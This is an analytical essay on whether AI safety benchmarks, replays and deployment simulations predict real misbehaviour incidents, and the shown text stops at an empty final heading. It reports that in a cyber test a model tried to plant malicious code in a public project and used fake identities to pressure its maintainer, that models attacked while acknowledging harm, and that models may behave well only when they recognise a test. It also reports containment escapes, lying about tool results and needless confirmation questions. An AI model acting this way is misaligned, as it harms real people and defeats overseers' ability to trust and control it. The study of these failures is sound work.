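Investigations of single incidents avoid some of these problems because investigators know what the model did and how many times they ran it. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been running a hacking exercise in which a model must find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

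According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted area. But models also left the permitted area in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

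This could be counted as one incident, 10 or 19. AISI declared one security incident, which involved 10 runs and 19 separate actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives the Mythos 5 figure of nine out of 43.

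A Poisson comparison shows how strongly these figures suggest that Mythos 5 was worse. If the two models had the same rate per run, and each affected run was independent of the others, then each of the ten had a 43/78 chance, or about 55%, of involving Mythos 5. The chance of at least nine out of ten is

10 × 0.551⁹ × 0.449 + 0.551¹⁰ ≈ 0.024

Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives about 5%, which is borderline. If we count actions instead, the chance of at least 17 out of 19 is about 0.0016, fifteen times smaller than the figure before doubling. The evidence looks far stronger even though the events are the same. Counting actions is a mistake here because a model that has begun this kind of behavior will usually take several related steps.

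Even the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run could cause others. The comparison also assumes that both models faced equally difficult versions of the task. This incident alone is therefore weaker evidence for a difference than 5% suggests.

With fewer incidents, it is very hard to show that one model is safer than another. If two models have the same exposure and five incidents between them, even a 5–0 split is not significant at the 5% level, because a split that extreme would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵) if their true rates were equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has half its predecessor's incident rate, a tester would need about 73 incidents, roughly 49 from the old model and 24 from the new. Testers use simulations because nobody should want that many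 serious incidents to happen.

### What happened in the replays

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported two sets of simulations that AISI had run without internet access. In one set, AISI restarted the original exercise just before the worst action and gave the model a summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

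Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Still, the results are direct evidence against one kind of safety indicator, a test that asks a model whether an action would be wrong. Such a test may reveal little about whether the model will take that action many hours into a difficult task.

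The other set used 100 new scenarios with the same basic structure, each run two to five times per model. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7 |
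| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0 |

A score of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a model attacks with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no attacks in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't reasonably rule out:

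p ≈ 3 ÷ N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. The limit is 3/300, or 1%, for Opus 5.5 and 3/500, or 0.6%, for GPT-5.5. The data therefore can't distinguish Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.1, which attacked once in 300 runs, or show with any confidence that Opus 5.5 is safer than Opus 5.

These limits are too low if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to turn out the same way. If they always do, Opus 5.5's 300 runs contain only 100 independent results, and the limit rises to 3%. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 30,000 attacks.

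Practical obstacles also help explain GPT-5.5's zero, which makes it less reassuring. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason stated in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, while the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that holds back only because it can't carry out the attack may go ahead when the task gets easier or the next version gets better at it.

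### Two readings of the improvement

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's training could have made the newer models safer, or they could have behaved well because they recognised the test, in which case they might act differently in real use.

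There is some evidence of real improvement. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and found that it had generally decreased across its released models. More alignment training reduced it on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, but a model's ability to recognise tests could affect that result too. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. Better alignment and test recognition probably both contributed, but the replays can't show how much each did.

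Looking only at runs in which the model shows no suspicion helps less than it seems to, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Those runs may also have more or less realistic temptations than the rest, so they may not be a fair sample of the scenarios.

A test can instead overstate the danger if the model correctly concludes that no real person can be hurt, because it may then attack where it otherwise wouldn't. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% score is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replays of a different incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. This is only partly reassuring, because in July Mythos 5 had said that a real person was simulated.

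Newer models don't always attack less, either. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A forecast based on the trend in Anthropic's models would have wrongly predicted a decrease.

The measured rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the rates for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both tests, but the newer models' rates differed between the tests by a factor of thirty or more. A ranking of models might hold in real use even if the measured rates don't.

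### What pre-release tests had indicated

In June 2026, the month before the AISI incident, Anthropic published a system card, the report of test results that accompanies a new model, for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and better than that of all other previous Claude models. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

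This did badly as a ranking. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Part of that gap is misleading, because Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with a higher limit. AISI also modelled the scenarios on a situation in which Mythos 5 had failed severely, so it isn't surprising that Mythos 5 did worst in them. Scenarios based on another model's worst failure might have produced a different ranking. But neither effect seems large enough to make the two models' attack rates "roughly comparable".

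The warning about recklessness was accurate but had little predictive value. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, and nobody can use a warning that applies to several models to predict which one will cause an incident or how bad it will be. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a test with a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such tests, which should help catch a repeat of the July events but can't show how well its other tests predict failures nobody has seen yet.

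Incidents also depend on things that no test of the model would measure. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people lump together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally left tests connected to the internet, and AISI had connected its test on purpose. According to Martin, the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Two models with identical tendencies could therefore have very different incident records if only one developer had configured its network properly.

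Even the cause assigned to a single incident can change as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic described the incidents in its own tests as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and reckless. These events would have been in a different category in a database compiled in August than in one compiled in October, and the choice of database would have changed the score of an indicator meant to forecast misalignment.

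### Incidents that depend on disclosure

All of these cases are public because the organisations involved chose to publish them. AISI searched its archives after the July incident, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts. When an organisation doesn't search its records, outsiders can't tell whether it had no such incidents or had some that were never reported.

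OpenAI maintains a public page of misalignment reports and notices. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, it contains notices about three incidents, published between 26 August and 11 September, and nine other reports of misbehaviour. The notice about the Hugging Face incident is dated 26 August, but OpenAI first disclosed the incident in July. A chart of cases by publication date could therefore show a surge of misbehaviour in a month when the agents behaved no worse than usual. It would also omit cases that OpenAI decided not to publish or never noticed.

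This makes comparisons between companies especially unreliable. A company that investigates its agents and publishes a dozen cases will look worse than one that publishes none, however their models behave. An indicator that predicts published cases might be predicting how willing companies are to publish them. If customers or regulators used the count to judge safety, companies would have a reason to publish less, and the record would become even less complete.

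Outside testing is largely voluntary too. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models for the first time. AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its October replays, but any forecast based on those results would have come too late for the release.

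## Studies that compare benchmark scores with other tests and later performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because incident records are so incomplete, researchers usually check a safety benchmark against something easier to obtain, such as another benchmark or a set of hidden questions. These comparisons can reveal a bad benchmark, but few test whether a score predicts what happens after a model's release.

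### Construct, convergent and predictive validity

Psychologists developed the vocabulary for this problem because they can't measure traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies that vocabulary to language models.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. If most wrong answers come from bad reasoning, the score has low construct validity as a measure of bias.

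Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024. All three are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, so models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* recounts a case in which internal validation had little predictive validity. The company Epic made a system to warn hospital doctors of sepsis, which did well in internal validation but, in use, missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 18% of patients.

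A claim that a metric predicts incidents needs evidence of predictive validity, meaning that the metric's scores forecast later incidents. Convergent validity, or agreement with other tests, isn't enough, because two benchmarks can agree perfectly while neither measures whatever causes the incidents. A metric can predict incidents without construct validity, that is, without measuring what it claims to measure. For example, a bias score that actually measures reasoning could forecast complaints about bias as long as models that reason better are also less biased. But the forecasts would fail without warning when a developer released a model that reasoned well and was still biased, so forecasters have good reason to find out what a score measures.

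### What benchmark designers check

Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured what users want. Of the articles, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many reported differences could be due to chance. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review leaves out tests that AI companies released without a conference paper.

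*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules). Only two looked for kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. This is a serious weakness when benchmarks are used to forecast incidents, since the failures in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise arose in a situation that Anthropic had never tested.

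They also found that 79% of the benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A model that is rude in 2% of its answers can therefore get the same score as one that gives dangerous medical advice in 2%.

A pass rate also ignores how often people make the kind of request being tested. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

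estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

The share of requests in each category comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations that users agreed to release. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests related to self-harm and 4.9% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the estimated frequency of failures was about six times as high for them, at 7 per 100,000 requests instead of 1. Weighting failure rates this way assumes that benchmark prompts are about as hard to refuse as real requests, which seems doubtful when testers write the prompts to provoke failures.

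### How well safety benchmarks agree with each other

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly to rank and four on which formatting problems distorted the scores. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

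Scores on capability benchmarks for the same subject, such as reasoning or knowledge, consistently had positive correlations with each other. Scores on safety benchmarks often didn't, and the correlations among tests of refusal, of bias and of the ability to recognise unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative.

This limits how well such benchmarks can predict incidents. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of r with the same outcome, then

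lowest possible correlation between the benchmarks = 2r² − 1

If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.9 with later incidents, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, their correlations with incidents can't both exceed 0.71 (the square root of one half). At least one must then be a mediocre predictor of incidents, although each could still predict a different outcome well.

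Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several distinct tendencies, and sound tests of different tendencies needn't agree. This is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but anyone who forecasts "bias incidents" from a single bias score then has to explain which tendency causes the incidents.

The way benchmarks are scored also predicts how well they agree. Desai and colleagues sorted tests into three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked against a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. When they sorted tests only by whether a language model graded them, sharing a subject no longer predicted agreement. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect which kinds of answers the grading models score highly.

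Two other studies from late 2026 reached compatible results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks of harmful behaviour and found that scores depended on details of the testing procedure. Construct validity held up for concrete harms but largely failed for harms that depend on values or context. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Several underlying dimensions predicted a model's answers to unseen items far better than a single number did, which suggests that the results don't reflect a single tendency to refuse such requests. A total score therefore averages several things, perhaps only one of which is relevant to a given kind of incident.

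### Safety scores that track general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks partly measure general capability. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the weighted combination that varied most across models. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the capability results. They then calculated its rank correlation with a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

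| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
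| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could raise its score on those just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. Random scores, for example, would have a correlation of about zero.

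A safety score that is strongly linked with capability may still help forecast incidents, because more capable models may make fewer harmful mistakes. But anyone can forecast from capability without running a safety test, so the safety score is useful only if it improves on that forecast. The table also leaves unclear whether to expect more or fewer incidents from more capable models. These models looked safer on the first three benchmarks and less safe on the last two, and the weaknesses measured by either group could lead to incidents.

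The models in that study are now very old, but Desai and colleagues found much the same in 2026. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject, though the correlation with capability was sometimes negative. The accuracy score on BBQ had an average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

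### Agreement between WildChat scores and Petri

Against this background, the agreement found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is remarkable. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies write the next reply in each of 10,000 WildChat conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. The resulting ranking of models agreed with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight.

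Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both. WildChat was not designed to test resistance to oversight. It consists largely of short, ordinary chats from 2023 and 2024, and about 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. If so, researchers could learn a lot about rare and dangerous failures from a cheap test on public data. Alternatively, common faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals may largely determine Petri's overall score, despite its aim. Both rankings would then measure general quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about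 the dangerous failures.

The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the agreement, because safety scores often track something general. Researchers could test this by ranking the models only on Petri's most serious categories. If that ranking still agreed with the WildChat ranking, that would support the first explanation.

The two rankings might also agree for less interesting reasons. Both sets of scores showed a similar trend over time, and a shared trend alone can put models in a similar order. Sheahan and Carroll also inferred the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. Both methods use language models as judges, and these may share biases. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the WildChat ranking with a judge based on OpenAI's o3 and got almost the same order (0.971), but this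 can't rule out a bias shared by OpenAI's models.

This is evidence of convergent validity, whatever the explanation. Sheahan and Carroll separately tested predictive validity by comparing WildChat results with failure rates in real use of ChatGPT.

### Commonsense benchmarks and applied tasks

More demanding studies test whether a benchmark predicts performance on tasks that resemble its intended use, and whether it does so better than a measure of general capability. Researchers have done this more thoroughly for commonsense than for safety. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models from six families, including Llama and Qwen. It compared scores on four popular commonsense benchmarks, and on improved versions of each, with scores on eight applied tasks. These tasks included noticing when someone holds a false belief, understanding sarcasm and judging whether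 a sequence of physical events is possible.

The benchmarks predicted performance reasonably well on only a few tasks, mainly those about false beliefs and physical events. The three models that did best on a benchmark were rarely the three best on a task, and a model's rank changed by an average of six places between the two. Cleaning up a benchmark's faulty questions didn't make it a better predictor, and one revision reduced the correlation with the false-belief task from 0.88 to 0.35.

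Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for each model's size, its family and its scores on three tests unrelated to commonsense. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no significant correlation remained. But the analysis had little power, because with 23 models and at least seven control variables, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the benchmarks had only been measuring general capability.

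They also tried to predict how models from an unseen family would perform. They fitted a regression on five families, forecast the scores of the sixth, and repeated this for each family in turn. They measured accuracy with an R² on the models left out, which can be negative, like the out-of-sample R² for stock returns.

| Task | R² from size and general tests | R² with commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
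| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Physical events | 0.04 | 0.45 |

These large improvements suggest that the benchmarks contain some information beyond general capability. The figures are for accuracy and use whichever set of commonsense scores worked best, so selection may have inflated them slightly. For sarcasm and for a test of emotional understanding, every version that used commonsense scores had a negative R². A benchmark can therefore predict one task well and be useless for another that its name seems to cover equally well. The applied tasks were small multiple-choice tests of 31 to about 200 questions, so even the successes don't show that the benchmarks predict how a model behaves with real users.

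### Public and hidden rankings in an agent competition

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), an IBM-led paper, argues that rankings on public benchmarks don't carry over to new tasks. It reports a correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden rankings in a competition with 149 teams. Another IBM-led paper, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), gives the details.

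The teams improved AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. All of them used the same language model and could change only part of the code. One track covered planning a task, and the other executing a given plan. During the competition, teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on 11 public scenarios. Afterwards, the organisers ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios involving types of equipment the teams had not seen.

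Most of the 149 teams never got that far. The organisers re-tested 20 entries for planning and 13 for execution.

| Track | Entries | Mean public score (%) | Mean hidden score (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

The correlation of −0.13 therefore comes from 13 teams in one of the two tracks, and it isn't significantly different from zero (p = 0.71). According to the paper on the results, public scores carry no signal about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. This more cautious reading is right, because even if the true correlation were 0.5, a study with 13 teams would find a significant correlation only about 40% of the time.

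The scores were also very coarse. Each of the 11 scenarios was worth about nine points, and a team with a true success rate of 50% would typically score about 15 points too high or too low by chance. The leader in execution fell from 73% to 45%, a drop of only three scenarios, from eight solved to five.

Teams can submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard and keep their best result, so a high score can be partly luck. Suppose a team submits ten versions of an agent, each with an independent 50% chance of solving any scenario. The highest of the ten scores will be about 73% on average, but that version's expected score on hidden scenarios is still 50%. Real versions resemble each other, so the inflation would normally be smaller, but the competition allowed up to 50 attempts. A company that trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score risks overstating its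 safety in the same way.

The 11.3-point drop in the planning track is about what one would expect from selection, but the hidden scenarios may also have been harder, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The average barely fell in the execution track, so selection probably had little effect there unless the hidden scenarios were easier. The planning ranking stayed reasonably similar despite the drop in scores.

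The hidden scenarios were still test questions about capability. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by how well their position holds up on new tasks, but acknowledges having no data that connect these rankings to outcomes in real use, such as fewer incidents or false alarms.

### The missing comparison with incidents

To settle whether safety scores predict incidents, a study would need to compare many models' pre-release scores with the incidents each model later caused, adjusted for how much people used it. A search of arXiv preprints from June 2025 onwards found no such study. The search didn't cover older papers, news or the rest of the web, so one may exist.

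The closest evidence is a medical study of harm in use, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a set of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee safe use. But the study didn't compare scores across models, so it can't show whether models with better scores cause fewer incidents.

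## Forecasts of model misbehaviour fixed before the outcomes were seen

OpenAI has tested safety forecasts against outcomes closer to real use than another benchmark. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. They then measured how often it did, but did not count incidents or check whether any of the replies led to harm.

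### How the simulation works

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the old model at random, and have the new model write the next reply in each.
2. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
3. Grade every reply, and freeze the rate for each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.
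4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate and sexual material, and most of the others covered deceptive or unhelpful behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the team saw the outcomes. The team reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

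The sample covers ordinary chats by people who let OpenAI use their data. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that calls the model directly, and the coding agent Codex. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during OpenAI's own testing, so even a perfect forecast for this sample would have given no warning of it.

### Two baselines and a scoring rule

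The previous-rate baseline was GPT-5.2's rate in each category. It plays the same part here as the historical-average benchmark does for stock returns.

The other baseline used OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts, which covered nine of the 20 categories. The team fitted lines on logarithmic scales to data from three earlier models, then used those lines to turn GPT-5.4's test results into forecasts.

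To score a forecast p, the team counted the number of failures K among N real replies and calculated

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest on average when p equals the true rate, so forecasters can expect their best score by reporting their actual estimate. A forecast of zero would get an infinite score if even one failure occurred. To prevent this, the team added half a failure to every count before turning it into a forecast.

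For rare failures, the difference between two forecasts' scores is approximately

simulation − baseline − observed × ln(simulation ÷ baseline)

where each name stands for a rate. A negative result favours the simulation. GPT-5.2 had produced hateful content in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies, or 17.9 after the half-failure adjustment. The simulation forecast 25.1 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 39.0. The difference is 25.1 − 17.9 − 39.0 × ln(25.1/17.9), or −6.0 per 100,000. The simulation forecast too small a rise, but the baseline forecast none.

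For harassment, the previous rate was 56.0, the forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4. The same calculation gives +7.6, so the team would have predicted this more accurately by repeating the previous rate.

### Results against the previous rate

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous rate | Simulation | Observed | Score difference |
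|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |

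The results don't support the team's main hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test whether chance could explain the result, the team reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination. In about 66% of the combinations, the average difference was at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one (p = 0.66).

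A few common failures largely determine this result. The 20 differences add up to +64.6, in the baseline's favour. Excluding fabricated facts would have tipped the total in the simulation's favour, while excluding lying about tools would have made the baseline's lead two and a half times as large. Extremism barely affects the total, even though the simulation underestimated it by a factor of 3.5. The scoring rule also ignores severity, so extremist propaganda counts for less than needless questions because it is rarer.

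Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where behaviour had changed. Measured by the ratio between forecast and observed rate, the simulation was closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

This comparison favours the simulation because it selects categories by their outcomes. If a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the previous rate was wrong by at least that much. Before a release, a developer can't know which rates will change that much, only which ones the simulation forecasts will. The simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's rate in eight categories, and it beat the baseline in four of them. For example, it was right on lying about tools and confirmation hacking, but wrong on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

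### Results against difficult prompts

The simulation scored better than the difficult-prompt forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

Nearly all of the simulation's advantage came from three categories.

| Category | Difficult-prompt forecast | Simulation | Observed |
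|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 had failed none of the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, while earlier models had failed between 8% and 16% of them. The forecast therefore extended a line through three points far beyond the data. The invented investor in the five-year example made the same mistake with the dividend-price ratio. For extremism, no model had failed any prompts, so there were no failures to fit a line to.

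The previous rates were also more accurate than the difficult-prompt forecasts on these nine categories, by almost as much as the simulation was. OpenAI would have made better forecasts by ignoring its difficult-prompt results than by converting them this way. Difficult prompts may still help find failures, and a more cautious conversion might have predicted rates better.

### Direction of change

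A developer may care less about the exact rate of a problem than about whether it will get worse. To predict the direction of change, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. They did this for nine content categories over three releases, or 27 changes in all. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

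The difficult prompts got the direction right for seven of the 13 changes. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where they showed no change because every model had scored zero. They were right in seven of the ten cases where they gave a direction. Nine of the 13 changes come from the reconstructed forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, counting changes of any size, both methods got seven of nine directions right.

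Comparing two simulations helps because some of their errors cancel. The simulation of GPT-5.2 put harassment at 37.6 per 100,000, far below the real 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 therefore meant almost no change, although next to the real rate it looked like a steep fall. One could scale the old real rate by the simulated change:

56.0 × 36.5 ÷ 37.6 ≈ 54.4

This is much closer to the observed 63.4. For hate, the same adjustment raises the forecast from 25.1 to about 31, which is also closer to the observed value. But it improves the forecasts for only four of the nine categories, and it worsens those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

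### Correlation across categories

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because common failures stay common and rare ones stay rare. In the GPT-5.4 data, fabricated facts are about 70 times as frequent as extremism. Any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation, even if it can't predict changes in the rates.

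The previous-rate baseline forecasts no change in any category's rate, yet it correlates with the outcome almost as strongly as the simulation does. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.87 for the baseline and 0.88 for the simulation.

A better test is to correlate the forecast change from GPT-5.2's rate with the actual change. On the same data, the correlation is about 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. The simulation therefore seems to contain information about change, but one large forecast error can obscure it. Both correlations may be slightly too high, because any error in GPT-5.2's measured rate affects the forecast and actual changes in the same way.

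### New kinds of misbehaviour

The team also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies, and it found none. Misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and the team assumed that it would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times.

Nobody knows whether the search is that sensitive. The only evidence comes from calculator hacking, a new behaviour in which GPT-5.1 passed off browser calculations as searches. The team later ran its search on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour. But calculator hacking was fairly common in that model, so this result is only weak evidence that the search would find rarer or better hidden failures.

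### The amended preregistration

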